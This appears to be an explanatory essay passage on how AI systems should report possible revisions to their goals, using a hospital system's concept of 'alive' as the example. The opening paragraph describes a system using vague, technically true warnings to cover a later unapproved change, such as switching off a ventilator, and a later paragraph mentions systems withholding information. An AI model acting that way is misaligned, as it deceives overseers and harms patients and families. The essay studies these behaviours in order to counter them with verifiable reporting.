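Someone who wanted to be free to change a goal later could ask for a report with a true, responsible-sounding statement such as "what counts as alive may evolve with medical understanding". If the system later switched off a ventilator against the family's wishes, its developer could cite that statement and say the hospital had been warned.

Vagueness isn't always dishonest. According to Clinton, the lawyers who drafted a model American law on death in 1981 deliberately avoided saying how the brain definition related to the heart and lung definition, so that every state could accept it. It is now the law in 37 states, but the vagueness caused lasting confusion about what it means. An attempt to revise it began in 2020 and stopped in 2023 without agreement.

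A hospital can make evasion harder by asking for checkable details. It could refuse any warning that doesn't include a specific patient, observation or number, and keep a dated copy of the report where neither the system nor its developer can edit it. It should also make clear that a warning doesn't give the system permission to change the concept. When a trigger occurs, the system should keep treating the patient under the old concept until the hospital has read the new report and agreed to the change.

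A system can honestly give a vague warning when it has no more information. It can still put the warning in a form the hospital can score, such as "30%, and I can't tell you which patients". A system that withholds information could give the same answer, but doing so regularly would worsen its Brier scores.

### What to infer from an honest report with no warning

How much a hospital should infer from silence depends on how often the system would have warned it. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the concept of "alive" will change in the next five years. It knows from experience that the system gives a warning before 70% of revisions, and also in 10% of the cases where no revision follows. If the report contains no warning, the chance of a revision is:

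(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 8%

So silence from this system is fairly reassuring. But if the system gave a warning before only 10% of revisions, the same calculation would give 20%, and the hospital would learn nothing from the silence. The lower warning rate is probably more realistic for revisions that begin with something the system can't represent, such as the moved coin for the game-playing agent.

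If nobody asked the system for warnings, the hospital shouldn't infer anything from their absence. A system asked "What is your goal?" can honestly answer "Keep every patient alive" without ever having considered whether the three signs might stop occurring together.

A report is more useful if the system states what it checked. "I found no borderline cases" could mean that the system checked two combinations of signs or all eight. If it instead writes, "I compared my verdicts on all eight combinations of heartbeat, breathing and responsiveness, and did not consider whether lost signs can return," a surgeon will know what to ask next.
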